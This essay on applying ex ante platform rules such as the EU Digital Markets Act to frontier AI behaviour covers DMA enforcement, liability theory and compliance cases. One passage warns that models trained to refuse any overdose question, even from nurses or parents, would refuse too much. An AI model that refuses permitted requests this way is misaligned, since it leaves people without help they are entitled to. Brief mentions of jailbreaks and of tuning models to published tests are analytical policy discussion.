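# Platform Conduct Rules as a Model for Regulating the Behaviour of Deployed Frontier AI

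## What conduct rules set in advance are, and what it would mean to apply them to AI models

Platform conduct rules are legal duties that set in advance how a few very large digital companies must treat the businesses and people who depend on their services. The European Union's version, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), has bound its first companies since March 2024, and the United Kingdom's regime began in January 2025. To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to show only that the company broke it, not that anyone was harmed. Lawyers call such a duty an ex ante obligation, as opposed to ex post enforcement, which starts from harm that has already happened or that the authority can show to be likely.

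The same method might also work for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. A legislature would set rules in advance for how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini must behave in public use, and a regulator would enforce them against the company without waiting for an injury. Platform rules mostly protect competition, while rules for AI mostly protect safety, so the content of platform rules, such as a ban on ranking one's own shopping service first, has little to offer AI safety. Their form might still be useful, including whom they bind, who has to prove what, and how a regulator fills in a vague duty.

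### One kind of conduct under two kinds of law

The ranking ban is a good example because the EU has acted against the same conduct both ways. In 2017 the European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, fined Google about €2.4 billion under ordinary competition law for favouring its own comparison shopping service. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) summarises the case. Google showed its own service in boxes with pictures, while rivals appeared as plain blue links that its algorithms were prone to demote. Google appealed twice and lost the final appeal in September 2024, seven years after the Commission's decision.

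The Commission had a lot to prove in that case. Holding a dominant position is lawful, and the Court accepted that a dominant company does not, as a general rule, break the law by treating its own products better than a competitor's. The conduct was an abuse because of the characteristics of the market and the specific circumstances. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled the part of the decision about general search because it found no proof of even potential anticompetitive effects there.

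Now the ex ante version. Article 6(5) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) forbids a designated company to rank its own services above similar ones from third parties, or to favour them when it collects and indexes the pages that feed the ranking. Google had to comply from 7 March 2024. In July 2026 the Commission fined it €460 million for failing to, as the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced (the rest of that sum was for a separate breach). Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rival services, suppliers or users. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026), the Commission answered that it had no duty to investigate harm, even when weighing how grave the breach was. It relied on recital 11 of the *Digital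 Markets Act*, which sets the aim of fair and contestable markets "independently from the actual, potential or presumed effects" of a company's conduct on competition. (A contestable market is one where a newcomer has a real chance of displacing the incumbent.)

A rule written in advance removes the argument about harm, but the parties can still argue about what the rule covers. According to PPC Land, the Commission still had to show that Google offers services distinct from its search engine, that third parties offer similar services, and that Google gives its own more prominence. The decision runs to 153 pages. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) dates the opening of proceedings to 25 March 2024, so the decision took almost 28 months, compared with the DMA's target of 12, and Google may still appeal.

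Civil liability is the other after-the-fact route. A comparison site that sues for lost traffic must ordinarily prove the loss and show that the defendant's conduct caused it. Such claims can succeed, and PPC Land mentions a Stockholm judgment awarding damages to the payments company Klarna over comparison shopping. But the claimant must know of the injury and be able to put a figure on it. Some of the harms people fear from AI models would be spread thinly over millions of users, or would be so large that compensation afterwards would be of little use.

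### How the Digital Markets Act works

The process starts with choosing the companies. Under Article 3 of the European Union's regulation, the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and users, and holds an entrenched position or foreseeably will soon. Numbers stand in for these phrases in the ordinary case:

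- For impact, the company needs EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it must provide the same service in at least three member states.
- For the gateway, the service needs at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- For entrenchment, it must have met those user numbers in each of the last three years.

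A company that crosses the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that its case is exceptional. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) reports that by April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 "core platform services" between them. These are services of the types listed in the DMA, such as search engines, browsers and operating systems, and the duties apply to each designated service separately.

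The duties apply six months after a gatekeeper is designated. Article 5 contains the more straightforward ones. For instance, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data across its services without consent, and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Article 6 contains duties that its heading marks as open to further specification, and these tend to need engineering judgement. They include the ranking ban and duties to let people uninstall apps and to give rivals the same access to operating-system features as the gatekeeper's own products get. Article 7 covers only messaging services and phases in its duties, starting with text messages between two people, then adding group chats within two years and calls within four.

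The company must show that it complies. Article 8 of the European Union's regulation requires the gatekeeper to "ensure and demonstrate compliance" through measures that are effective in achieving the aim of the duty, so a written policy that has no effect is not enough. Under Article 11, the gatekeeper must submit a detailed compliance report within six months of designation, update it at least once a year, and publish a summary. The Commission can also demand access to data, algorithms and information about testing (Article 21), a power that any regulator of AI models would want.

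Article 13 prohibits circumvention. A company may not split up a service to stay under the thresholds. A gatekeeper may not undermine a duty through contracts, technical means or interface design, or degrade the service for people who use their rights. These rules cover the result, whatever technique is used, which seems right for software that changes every week.

When it is unclear what a duty requires, the Commission mostly works it out through what it calls regulatory dialogue, continuing talks with the gatekeeper and affected third parties. If talks are not enough, the Commission can adopt a specification decision, a binding text that spells out how one gatekeeper must carry out one duty under Article 6 or 7. The decision does not find a breach or impose a fine. The Commission has six months from opening proceedings to adopt it, must send preliminary findings within the first three,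 and publishes a summary so that outsiders can comment. It can reopen the matter if the facts change materially or the measures do not work. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) is a recent example, on rival AI services' access to Android features.

The last resort is a non-compliance decision under Article 29, which must order the company to stop. The European Union's regulation caps the accompanying fine at 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for the same or a similar breach on the same service within eight years. Procedural failures, such as refusing access to test data, can bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover. To force compliance, the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. (Its July 2026 press release gives this as 5% of "total worldwide turnover", which would be far more.)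 PPC Land puts the 2025 turnover of Google's parent, Alphabet, at about €356.5 billion, so the ceilings would be about €35.6 billion for a first breach and €49 million for each day of delay. The actual fine was 0.13% of turnover. Three non-compliance decisions within eight years can lead to structural remedies.

The Commission can find a breach whether or not the conduct caused harm, but Article 30 allows a fine only if the gatekeeper acted intentionally or negligently. The few exceptions let the Commission suspend a duty that would threaten the gatekeeper's economic viability in the EU, or grant an exemption on grounds of public health or public security. The gatekeeper cannot defend itself by arguing that its conduct did more good than harm.

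The DMA already covers some AI products. Its list of core platform services includes "virtual assistants", meaning software that processes requests and gives access to other services or controls devices. None of the 23 designated services falls in that category, though the European Commission promises in its *DMA Review* to assess whether certain AI services should. If the Commission designated a chatbot, the company would owe duties about ranking, default settings, interoperability and data. Articles 5 to 7 do not address whether the chatbot helps someone make a weapon or encourages a user's delusions. The Commission could not add such a duty itself, because Article 12 lets it update the obligations only to address practices that limit contestability or treat business users unfairly. Article 1(5) also bars member states from imposing such a duty on companies because they are gatekeepers,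 so safety duties for models would need a separate law.

### The British variant

Under the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first designates a company and then writes duties for that company alone, rather than applying a common list. The CMA's *How the UK’s digital markets competition regime works* describes these duties, called conduct requirements, as tailored rules. Designation requires an investigation of up to nine months and a finding that the company has "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. A company has this status if it has substantial and entrenched market power, on a forecast of at least five years, and a position of strategic significance. Its turnover must also exceed £25 billion globally or £1 billion in the UK. The status lasts five years. Each conduct requirement must belong to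 a type that the Act permits, and the CMA must consult the public and judge the requirement proportionate to an aim of fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. One permitted type requires a company to explain changes likely to have a material impact on users and to give reasonable notice of them. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) contains a notice duty of this kind. The CMA has six months to investigate a suspected breach, and the law firm Ashurst gives the maximum penalty as 10% of global turnover. The Act also provides a defence that the DMA lacks, under which the CMA must drop the case if it accepts that the conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the damage to competition, that the benefits could not come about without the conduct, and that the conduct is proportionate and leaves effective competition in place.

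The British order of events is attractive for AI models because a regulator could write a duty to fit how one company's product works. But this approach also depends heavily on how well the regulator understands that product.

### What shapes a model's behaviour

Model behaviour means what a deployed model says and does, not the company's paperwork, prices or contracts. Several layers produce it, and the company can change some much faster than others.

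Training is the slow way to shape a model's behaviour. The company first trains a neural network to predict text, then trains it further on examples, feedback and graded tasks. It may use its published behaviour rules for the model, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to guide this further training. The result is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A tendency to refuse certain requests is spread across the weights, so engineers cannot simply look it up and edit it. A major round of training takes weeks or months, though a narrow adjustment can take far less.

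The remaining layers can change overnight:

- The system prompt is text that the company places ahead of the user's words in every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Rewriting a sentence of it can alter the tone, the permitted topics or the readiness to refuse.
- Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check what goes in and what comes out. They can block an answer or pass the request to a different model.
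- Tools let the model search the web, run code, send email or spend money. Adding one turns a bad answer into a possible bad action.
- Product settings cover the rest: whether the system remembers earlier conversations, how long the model may reason, what a teenager's account allows, and which set of weights answers under a given product name.

That last setting matters because training a new model is slow, but a company can switch users to a finished one with a change on a server, and the name on the screen can stay the same. The company's control has limits. Business customers who reach a model through a programming interface can write their own system prompts and connect their own tools, so the same weights may behave differently in the maker's app and at an airline's help desk. If a company releases the weights for download, whoever downloads them controls every layer, including further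 training.

Even when all the layers are unchanged, the same input can give different outputs. A language model produces text a piece at a time. It computes a score for each possible next piece, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one piece at random according to them. The usual formula makes the probability of piece *i* proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*), where *zᵢ* is the score and *T* is a setting called temperature. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, the start of a refusal and the start of a harmful answer, and the refusal scores two points higher. At a temperature of 1, the model begins to refuse about 88% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises this to about 98% without any retraining. Setting the temperature to zero in principle removes the random draw, but small differences can remain because servers process requests in batches and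 rounding errors depend on the batch. The words a user types are also rarely the whole input, which may include the date, stored memories and current web search results.

### A duty on the company and a result in the model

Search pages also vary from query to query, so the difference between platforms and models is one of degree. But engineers built Google's shopping box, and a regulator can point to the box and to the rule about who may appear in it. A harmful answer from a model may not correspond to any decision that someone made.

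A conduct rule for AI models can require a result or set duties for the company. "The model must never give instructions for making a nerve agent" describes a result, and a company can work hard towards it and still fail on some phrasing that no tester tried. "The company must test every new version for this, keep failures below a stated level and fix those it learns of within a week" describes duties that a company can perform. Such a duty needs to be measured by a violation rate, the share of cases of a defined kind in which the model breaks a stated rule. Suppose the rate is one in a thousand. An inspector who tries a hundred independent requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no violations, while a service that receives a million such requests a day would produce around a thousand violations daily. A clean inspection is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it appears, and a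 single bad transcript proves little more than that the rate is above zero.

The DMA offers a partial precedent for joining the two. Article 8 places the duty on the company and requires its measures to be effective, so results count as evidence about the measures. The negligence condition in Article 30 would also fit, because a fine would have to rest on something the company did or failed to do, such as releasing an untested version or leaving a known failure uncorrected. A chance failure by the model would not be enough. The DMA does not set a numerical limit on how much failure may remain under an effective measure.

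The duty would most naturally fall on the deploying company, which offers a frontier model to the public and is usually its developer. The terms in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can confuse readers here, because the Act calls such a company a "provider" and reserves "deployer" for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, outside purely personal use. If a bank offers its customers a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, the bank is a deployer under the Act and OpenAI is the provider of the model. The bank may well write the system prompt and choose the tools, but only OpenAI can retrain the model. A rule that named the wrong one of them would bind a company that could not carry it out.

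## The legal and economic arguments for and against the transfer

Lawmakers had to choose between detailed rules, vague duties and after-the-fact lawsuits long before digital platforms existed, and a good deal of theory explains when each works. Applied to AI models, that theory supports advance rules for some behaviours and counts against them for others.

### When a detailed rule is worth writing

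The law can set out what it requires before people act or decide it afterwards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, because its content is fixed in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a driver learns exactly what it meant only when a court decides. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compared the costs of the two. Rules cost more to make because someone has to research the right answer before writing them, while standards cost more to use because every driver and every judge has to work the answer out again. Kaplow also expected people to follow rules more closely, because they can find out what a rule requires at little cost.

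Suppose a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard but saves *c* each time someone applies it. If people apply the rule *n* times before it needs rewriting, it is worth writing when *n* × *c* is greater than *F*. The cases also have to be alike, or one rule will not fit them.

Laws on how AI models behave can apply to a very large number of conversations. A company's automated tests might check a million of them against the text of a rule, far more than any judge will read. A rule works well for requiring a model to tell users who sincerely ask that they are talking to a machine, because the question comes up constantly and the right answer is nearly always the same. It is much harder to write a rule against encouraging a user's delusions, because whether a reply does so depends on context, such as what the user said last week and whether they are writing a novel. A list of banned phrases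 would wrongly flag replies to novelists and miss a model that simply agreed with everything. A standard is better for this behaviour, at least until there are enough decided cases to generalise from.

The DMA's drafters had such cases. Nearly every duty in it goes back to something a particular company did and a competition authority investigated, as the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) points out in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*. (ICLE is an American think tank that generally argues against ex ante rules for technology companies.) Years of investigation and litigation had already produced much of the research that Kaplow describes. No comparable record exists of how AI models behave, so a legislature that wrote rules as detailed as the DMA's would have to guess a lot more.

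### When lawsuits are not enough

A legislature could also write no safety rules and let victims sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability costs less to run because courts get involved only after an accident. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows its own product best. Liability works badly when the harm could exceed the company's assets or when victims cannot trace the harm to the company.

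Limited assets and uncertain court outcomes can greatly weaken a company's incentive to prevent accidents. If an accident that would do harm *H* has a yearly chance *p* of happening, the expected harm is *p* × *H* a year. A company with assets *A* expects to pay only *p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*), where *q* is the chance that victims would win in court. Suppose a company worth €50 billion has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing €1 trillion of harm, and victims would have a 50% chance of winning. The expected harm is €100 million a year, but the company's expected bill is €2.5 million. If it considered only that bill, it would refuse to spend €3 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely.

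If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims would never have seen the conversation, and they would struggle to prove that the attacker learned the method from one company's model and not from a downloaded one or a textbook. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. But a customer who was wrongly promised a refund by an airline's chatbot has the transcript, knows the sum and can sue, so there is little need for an ex ante rule.

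An ex ante duty avoids the problem of limited assets because the regulator can fine a company for skipping a test even when nobody has been hurt. The fine only has to exceed what the company saved by skipping the test, an amount the company can nearly always pay.

The regulator may require the wrong test. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that regulation alone falls short because the regulator knows too little about the risk, while liability alone falls short because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better. This is an argument against letting compliance serve as a full defence in court. Without that defence, a company that passes every required test but knows of a danger the tests miss still has a reason to fix it, because it could be sued.

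### Letting the company write the rules

The knowledge problem has led some scholars to propose that companies do part of the regulator's work. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite describe "enforced self-regulation". Each company writes rules to fit its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, but breaking the approved rules is against the law. If management overrules the compliance staff, the head of compliance must tell the regulator.

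AI companies have already taken the first step by publishing behaviour rules for their models. The scheme would suit questions such as when an AI agent must ask permission before spending money or deleting files. Shopping agents and coding agents need different rules, and each company knows what its own tools can do. The regulator could approve each company's list of actions that need confirmation, and the company would then need the regulator's approval to remove an item.

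The danger is that companies would write easy rules for themselves. If the law enforced whatever a company had published, the company with the most detailed document would take on the most legal risk, so companies would have reason to publish less. The approval step is meant to prevent this, but it only works if the regulator can recognise a weak rule.

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer look at laws that require companies to plan. A company must identify its own hazards, choose controls, check that the controls work and keep records, but the law does not prescribe equipment or set a limit on the result. Food safety law, for example, requires processors to find the points where contamination could get in. Coglianese and Lazer think the approach works best where companies differ a lot from one another and the regulator cannot measure results cheaply.

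Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, fits that description fairly well. There is no agreed way to measure it across products, and a tutoring app and a companion app will fail in different ways. A regulator could still require each company to define sycophancy for its product, test every version for it and record what it did about the results.

A company can have excellent risk-management documents and still deploy a model that flatters its users. Management duties also assume that good management methods exist, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that established risk-management methods are still used comparatively little in frontier AI. The DMA's requirement that measures be effective would help, because a regulator could reject a plan that had no effect on the model.

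### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, assume in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that governments will regulate frontier AI. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure, and having regulators and outside experts closely watch how companies carry them out. More of the requirements would become detailed rules as knowledge improved.

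The level of detail is chosen separately for each requirement. Detailed rules make more sense when the risk is well understood, ways to reduce it are known and legal certainty is needed. They also make more sense when companies' interests diverge from the public's, since companies will then interpret a vague duty in their own favour. The detail should come from whichever body has the expertise and can update the text quickly.

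Schuett and colleagues considered nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper and preferred fairly abstract wording for most of them. One exception was reporting, where they thought a law could already list the kinds of information a company must hand over. For preventing misuse, the practice closest to model behaviour, they would leave the technique open because the best one keeps changing. Standards bodies would instead set objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Such an objective is more or less a limit on the violation rate, so in practice their approach could be quite specific about results.

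Two examples from Schuett and colleagues show how detailed rules can fail. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome without preventing serious accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues note, however, that nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, while AI regulators start with less. In the second example, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. This case is the more worrying precedent for AI, since a company could tune a model to a published test in much the same way.

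This lack of expertise is the weak point of their own proposal. They assume that companies' interests diverge from the public's and that regulators have limited knowledge and access. They address the first problem through close oversight, which requires the knowledge and access that regulators lack. They recognise this and urge governments to build expertise quickly and perhaps to station regulators permanently in the companies' offices. If a government adopted the principles but never hired people with the necessary expertise, the result would be close to voluntary self-regulation, despite the statute.

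Later work has mostly built on their proposal. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) applies it to the UK, with requirements that do not prescribe how to meet them, and a regulator that can revise them as the technology changes. The original proposal's assumption that many safety practices are immature still looks right, given the findings of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* two years later.

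### Four differences between platforms and models

The DMA selects companies by size and entrenchment, but the natural way to select AI companies is by what their models can do. A small laboratory with few users could release the most dangerous model in the world, and a very popular chatbot could run on a modest one. The better criterion depends on the behaviour being regulated. Flattery and emotional dependence do more damage as more people use a product, so a threshold like the DMA's 45 million monthly users would make sense for them. Capability is the better criterion for help with weapons, because a single user could do serious harm.

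Capability is harder to measure than user numbers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests using the computing power spent on training, with stricter requirements for larger models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that the frontier moves too quickly for such thresholds. It also argues against building the law around "the model", because newer "reasoning" models owe much of their ability to further training after the initial stage. It proposes regulating the companies at the frontier instead, but warns of regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

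The DMA also regulates selected companies, and this approach may suit AI better than it suits platforms. The competition lawyer Pınar Akman (2022), in *Regulating Competition in Digital Platform Markets*, notes that gatekeepers run very different businesses and that "gatekeeping" is not itself a line of business. Companies that build frontier models, by contrast, share a recognisable line of business.

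Platform regulators also get a lot of help from complainants. The comparison sites that Google demoted knew about it, could count their lost visitors and could afford lawyers. A person whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may be happy with the chatbot, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the product. Researchers, journalists and rival companies can help by testing models, but only the deploying company holds the full record of conversations. An AI regulator could therefore rely less on others to report problems and would need to do more monitoring itself. Ex ante duties do not solve this problem, because victims who know too little to sue also know too little to complain to a regulator.

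Harms also differ in how quickly they happen and whether they can be reversed. Google's rivals lost traffic over years, and changing the ranking can restore at least some of it, so even a 28-month proceeding can be useful. Some harms from models are similar, and a company can stop them with an update. But nobody can undo the release of a pathogen, and a company cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

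For sudden harms of this kind, the DMA is only partly "ex ante". Its duties exist in advance, but the Commission punishes breaches afterwards, and a gatekeeper does not need permission to launch a product. The Commission can issue interim orders in urgent cases, but only once it has preliminary evidence of a breach. Schuett and colleagues list measures that apply earlier, such as a licence, compulsory insurance or a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough). A legislature worried about weapons would have to add a measure like these, and the result would resemble the licensing of nuclear plants more than platform regulation.

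The last difference is that a company chooses how its search page works but has only imprecise influence over what its model says, so reducing one failure can increase another. Google can remove a shopping box without changing how it answers a medical question. But a company that fears fines for dangerous drug advice can train its model to refuse almost any question about overdoses, including questions from nurses and frightened parents. A duty to prevent harmful answers should therefore come with a check on needless refusals, or with something like the British defence for conduct whose benefits outweigh its damage. The DMA has no such defence, and copying it on this point would probably produce models that refuse too much.

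### Objections to the DMA itself

Akman's main complaint about the Commission's original draft of December 2020 was that many of its duties would not work automatically. By her count, seven of the eighteen duties in Articles 5 and 6 of the draft were prohibitions. To enforce a prohibition, the Commission has to investigate what the company did, which comes close to the competition case that the law was supposed to avoid. Akman discloses that Google commissioned an earlier article of hers and reports no current or recent ties to technology companies.

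She wanted "self-executing" duties instead, which a company can carry out without consulting the regulator, weighing other people's circumstances or using its own judgement. One of her examples is letting users uninstall preinstalled software. She also wanted a separate list of duties for each kind of service and objected to bans on conduct that sometimes benefits consumers.

The Google ranking case supports part of this, since the Commission needed 153 pages to apply a supposedly automatic rule. The best reply is that the Commission did not have to prove harm, which had been the hardest part of the 2017 case. The final law also makes gatekeepers demonstrate their compliance. Akman thought it made no sense to have a company report on things it had not done. That objection may be fair for a contract term but is less convincing for a model, because a company can test how often its model breaks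 the rule and report the result.

Her preference for self-executing duties is still good advice for AI. A duty to run a specified test before every release and keep the results for five years comes close to her definition, but a ban on models manipulating users does not, because a regulator would spend years arguing about what it means.

In *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*, Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026), who report no external funding, doubt that the EU had the power to pass the DMA in its present form. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The DMA relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market, but Schrepel and de Boiscuillé argue that the DMA is really competition law.

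Their clearest evidence is a pair of fines against Apple. In March 2024 the Commission fined Apple €1.84 billion under ordinary competition law for stopping music apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. In April 2025 it fined Apple another €500 million under the DMA for the same kind of restriction across the whole App Store. The treaties have a separate article for implementing competition law, Article 103, but it gives the European Parliament only a consultative role. The authors think Article 103 could not support a regime that skips case-by-case analysis anyway. They add that there was little to harmonise, because only Germany had a comparable law, and that Germany and Italy have continued to take parallel action against the same companies.

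There are decent replies to this objection, several of which Schrepel and de Boiscuillé discuss. EU courts give the legislature wide discretion under Article 114, and a likely future divergence between national laws can be enough to justify using it. Germany had already legislated, and Greece and Belgium were considering or making changes. Akman, who had many criticisms of the draft, thought the risk of fragmentation was real. The EU's telecoms rules also rest on Article 114 and operate alongside competition law. Schrepel and de Boiscuillé answer that the telecoms rules are designed to shrink as competition grows, while the DMA's duties have no end date. The deadline for challenging the DMA directly has passed, so they expect the question to reach the Court of Justice through a case in a national court. A gatekeeper could also raise it when appealing against a fine.

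An AI safety law would avoid much of the complaint about duplication, since competition law does not cover AI help with weapons, but the Article 114 argument could still be a problem. In 2000 the Court annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because its real object was public health and not the internal market, and a company could make a similar argument against a law on model behaviour. The natural reply is that the EU has long used Article 114 for product safety, but the drafters would still need to show that national AI laws differed or were likely to, a requirement that does not apply to the UK Parliament.

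ICLE objects that the DMA is already out of date. In 2023, when ChatGPT was still new, *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (Yasar, Chong et al.) proposed that the EU add certain AI software to the list of core platform services and treat some developers as gatekeepers. The EU did not change the list, and the proposal is now mostly of historical interest. ICLE thinks changing the list would not solve the problem, because AI agents may become the main route to shops and services without fitting any existing category. The economics of AI may also differ from those of existing platforms. A user of a foundation model gains little from the presence of other users, whereas a social network is useless without them. OpenAI and Anthropic grew quickly even though the established platforms had far more data. On this view, rules written before the market settles could discourage newcomers.

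This evidence is about competition, so it has less force against safety rules. If five strong companies compete, there may be no gatekeeper to restrain, but each can still release a model that helps an attacker, and competition may push them to release it sooner. ICLE does show that market power would be a poor basis for choosing which AI companies the rules should cover.

Legal categories can become outdated as technology changes. The Commission drafted the DMA almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and a safety law written for "chatbots" could age just as badly. A duty defined by behaviour, such as a ban on helping someone build a weapon, would apply equally to chatbots, agents and whatever replaces them.

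## What the disputes over compliance show

In March 2024 Apple, Google and Meta each told the Commission that they complied with the DMA. On 25 March, 18 days after the duties began to apply, the Commission opened five cases to check whether they did. Four ended in fines, and the fifth closed after Apple changed its product.

| Company and duty | What it offered as compliance | The Commission's objection | Preliminary findings | Outcome |
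|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: let apps send users to outside offers, free of charge (Article 5(4)) | Links out of the app, with limits, a warning sheet and fees | The limits and fees obstructed the offers | June 2024 | €500 million fine, 23 April 2025; latest terms in force 1 October 2026 |
| Meta: combine personal data across services only with consent (Article 5(2)) | A choice between agreeing and paying a subscription | No equivalent service that used less data | July 2024 | €200 million fine, 23 April 2025; new choice from January 2026 |
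| Apple: let users easily change browser and other defaults (Article 6(3)) | A screen listing browsers | The design might discourage a real choice | None | Closed without a fine, 23 April 2025 |
| Google Search: no favouring of its own services in ranking (Article 6(5)) | Richer boxes for comparison sites and fewer links to its own services | Google's own units stayed more prominent | 19 March 2025 | €460 million fine, 23 July 2026; new layout 8 September 2026 |
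| Google Play: let apps send users to outside offers, free of charge (Article 5(4)) | Links out of the app, with conditions and fees | Fees too high and charged for too long; limits on outside deals | 19 March 2025 | €430 million fine, 23 July 2026; revised terms under assessment |

The Apple and Meta cases took about 13 months, close to the DMA's 12-month target, while the two Google cases took almost 28. Rules about ranking are hard to enforce because investigators have to reconstruct past behaviour from technical and operational records, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Google's €890 Million DMA Penalty Package Starts a 60-Day Compliance Clock*. Investigators would have the same problem with a model's past answers, since the weights, system prompt and filters behind them may all have changed. But the work of reconstructing past behaviour can't fully explain the delay in the Google cases,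 because the Google Play case was about fees and contract terms and took just as long.

### What "free of charge" means in an app store

App stores take a commission on digital goods sold inside apps, so a developer may want to send customers to its own website, where it can charge less. Lawyers call this steering. Article 5(4) requires a gatekeeper to let developers, "free of charge", promote outside offers and make contracts with customers there.

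Apple permitted steering, but with restrictions. Cartel Damage Claims' *Commission Finds Apple in Violation of DMA* (2025) lists the main ones. Apple allowed one link per app for each EU country's store, and the link could not open a web page inside the app. Each time a user tapped the link, a disclosure sheet appeared before it opened. The Commission considered these restrictions unjustified.

Apple also argued that "free of charge" applied only to telling customers about an offer, which would have let it take a share of the resulting sale. The Commission decided that Apple could not charge for the sale either. Its reading is the more natural one, since the phrase comes before both verbs in the sentence. The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100109* (2025), fined Apple €500 million and ordered it to remove the restrictions.

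In June 2025 Apple loosened the rules on links and introduced a new set of charges. The *DMA Health Check* (April 2026) from the Coalition for App Fairness, a lobby group for developers, rates Apple's terms a failure both on letting developers inform customers and on fees. Apple had kept the warning sheet and split its charge into a "store services fee", an "initial acquisition fee" and a "core technology commission". The group has an interest in the outcome because the developers it represents would pay less if Apple lost, but the names and rates of the fees came from Apple's own terms.

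Apple made its next offer in August 2026, when it announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU and said that the changes resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution (Apple, 2026). The new terms also replaced a per-download fee, part of the business terms that the Commission had been investigating in a separate case since June 2024. According to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), the old fee was €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million, whereas developers now pay 5% of digital sales from apps distributed outside Apple's store. A free game distributed this way, with three million installations and no sales, would have owed €1 million a year under the old fee but would owe nothing under the new terms.

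Apple will charge 15% when an app in its store links customers to an outside purchase. This is hard to reconcile with a decision made only 16 months earlier that Apple must not charge for such sales. According to Xinhua, the Commission's spokesperson welcomed the changes and promised to monitor how Apple carried them out.

The Google Play decision may help to explain the 15%. The European Commission accepted that Google could charge for helping a developer win a new customer, but objected to the size of the fees and to how long Google went on collecting them. Article 5(4) of the DMA looked like a precise rule, but the Commission ended up applying it as a standard. In practice, "free of charge" seems to have come to mean something like "no more than a reasonable finder's fee". No developer could have worked that out from the article, which gives no number for what is reasonable.

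Google had also stopped developers from freely making deals with users elsewhere, including in rival app stores. It announced easier terms in August 2025, almost a year before the fine. The Commission called the changes "good progress" but still fined Google for the period of the breach.

### Meta's changing choices

Meta uses personal data from Facebook, Instagram and other sources to target advertising, so it needs users' consent under Article 5(2). In November 2023 it began offering EU users a choice between agreeing to this use of their data and paying a monthly subscription, starting at €9.99, for a version without ads.

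Meta defended this by citing a July 2023 judgment on data protection, in which the Court of Justice had said that a company could offer people who refuse consent an alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Commission replied that the DMA requires the alternative to be a service that uses less personal data but is otherwise equivalent. A paid service without ads is a different product, and a person who can't afford it has not consented freely.

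Meta added a third option in November 2024, a free version with ads based on less data. Some of those ads filled the screen and could not be skipped for a few seconds. The €200 million fine covers only March to November 2024, before this version appeared, and the Commission continued to assess it. In December 2025 the Commission announced another change. From January 2026, Meta would let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for ads with limited personalisation.

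Article 5(2) looked like one of the DMA's more straightforward duties, yet the Commission needed almost two years to get from Meta's "agree" box to a choice that the Commission regarded as real. Nobody disputed that Meta had asked for consent, but the Commission and Meta disagreed about the conditions under which people gave it.

### A case that closed without a fine

The remaining Apple case was about defaults. Article 6(3) requires a gatekeeper to let people uninstall apps and change default settings easily, and to show them a choice of browsers. Apple introduced a choice screen in March 2024, but the Commission suspected that its design kept people from making a real choice.

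Apple redesigned the screen later that year and made it easier to change defaults and delete built-in apps. The European Commission closed the case on 23 April 2025, the day it fined Apple over steering. In its review of the DMA, the Commission credits "a constructive dialogue" for this result.

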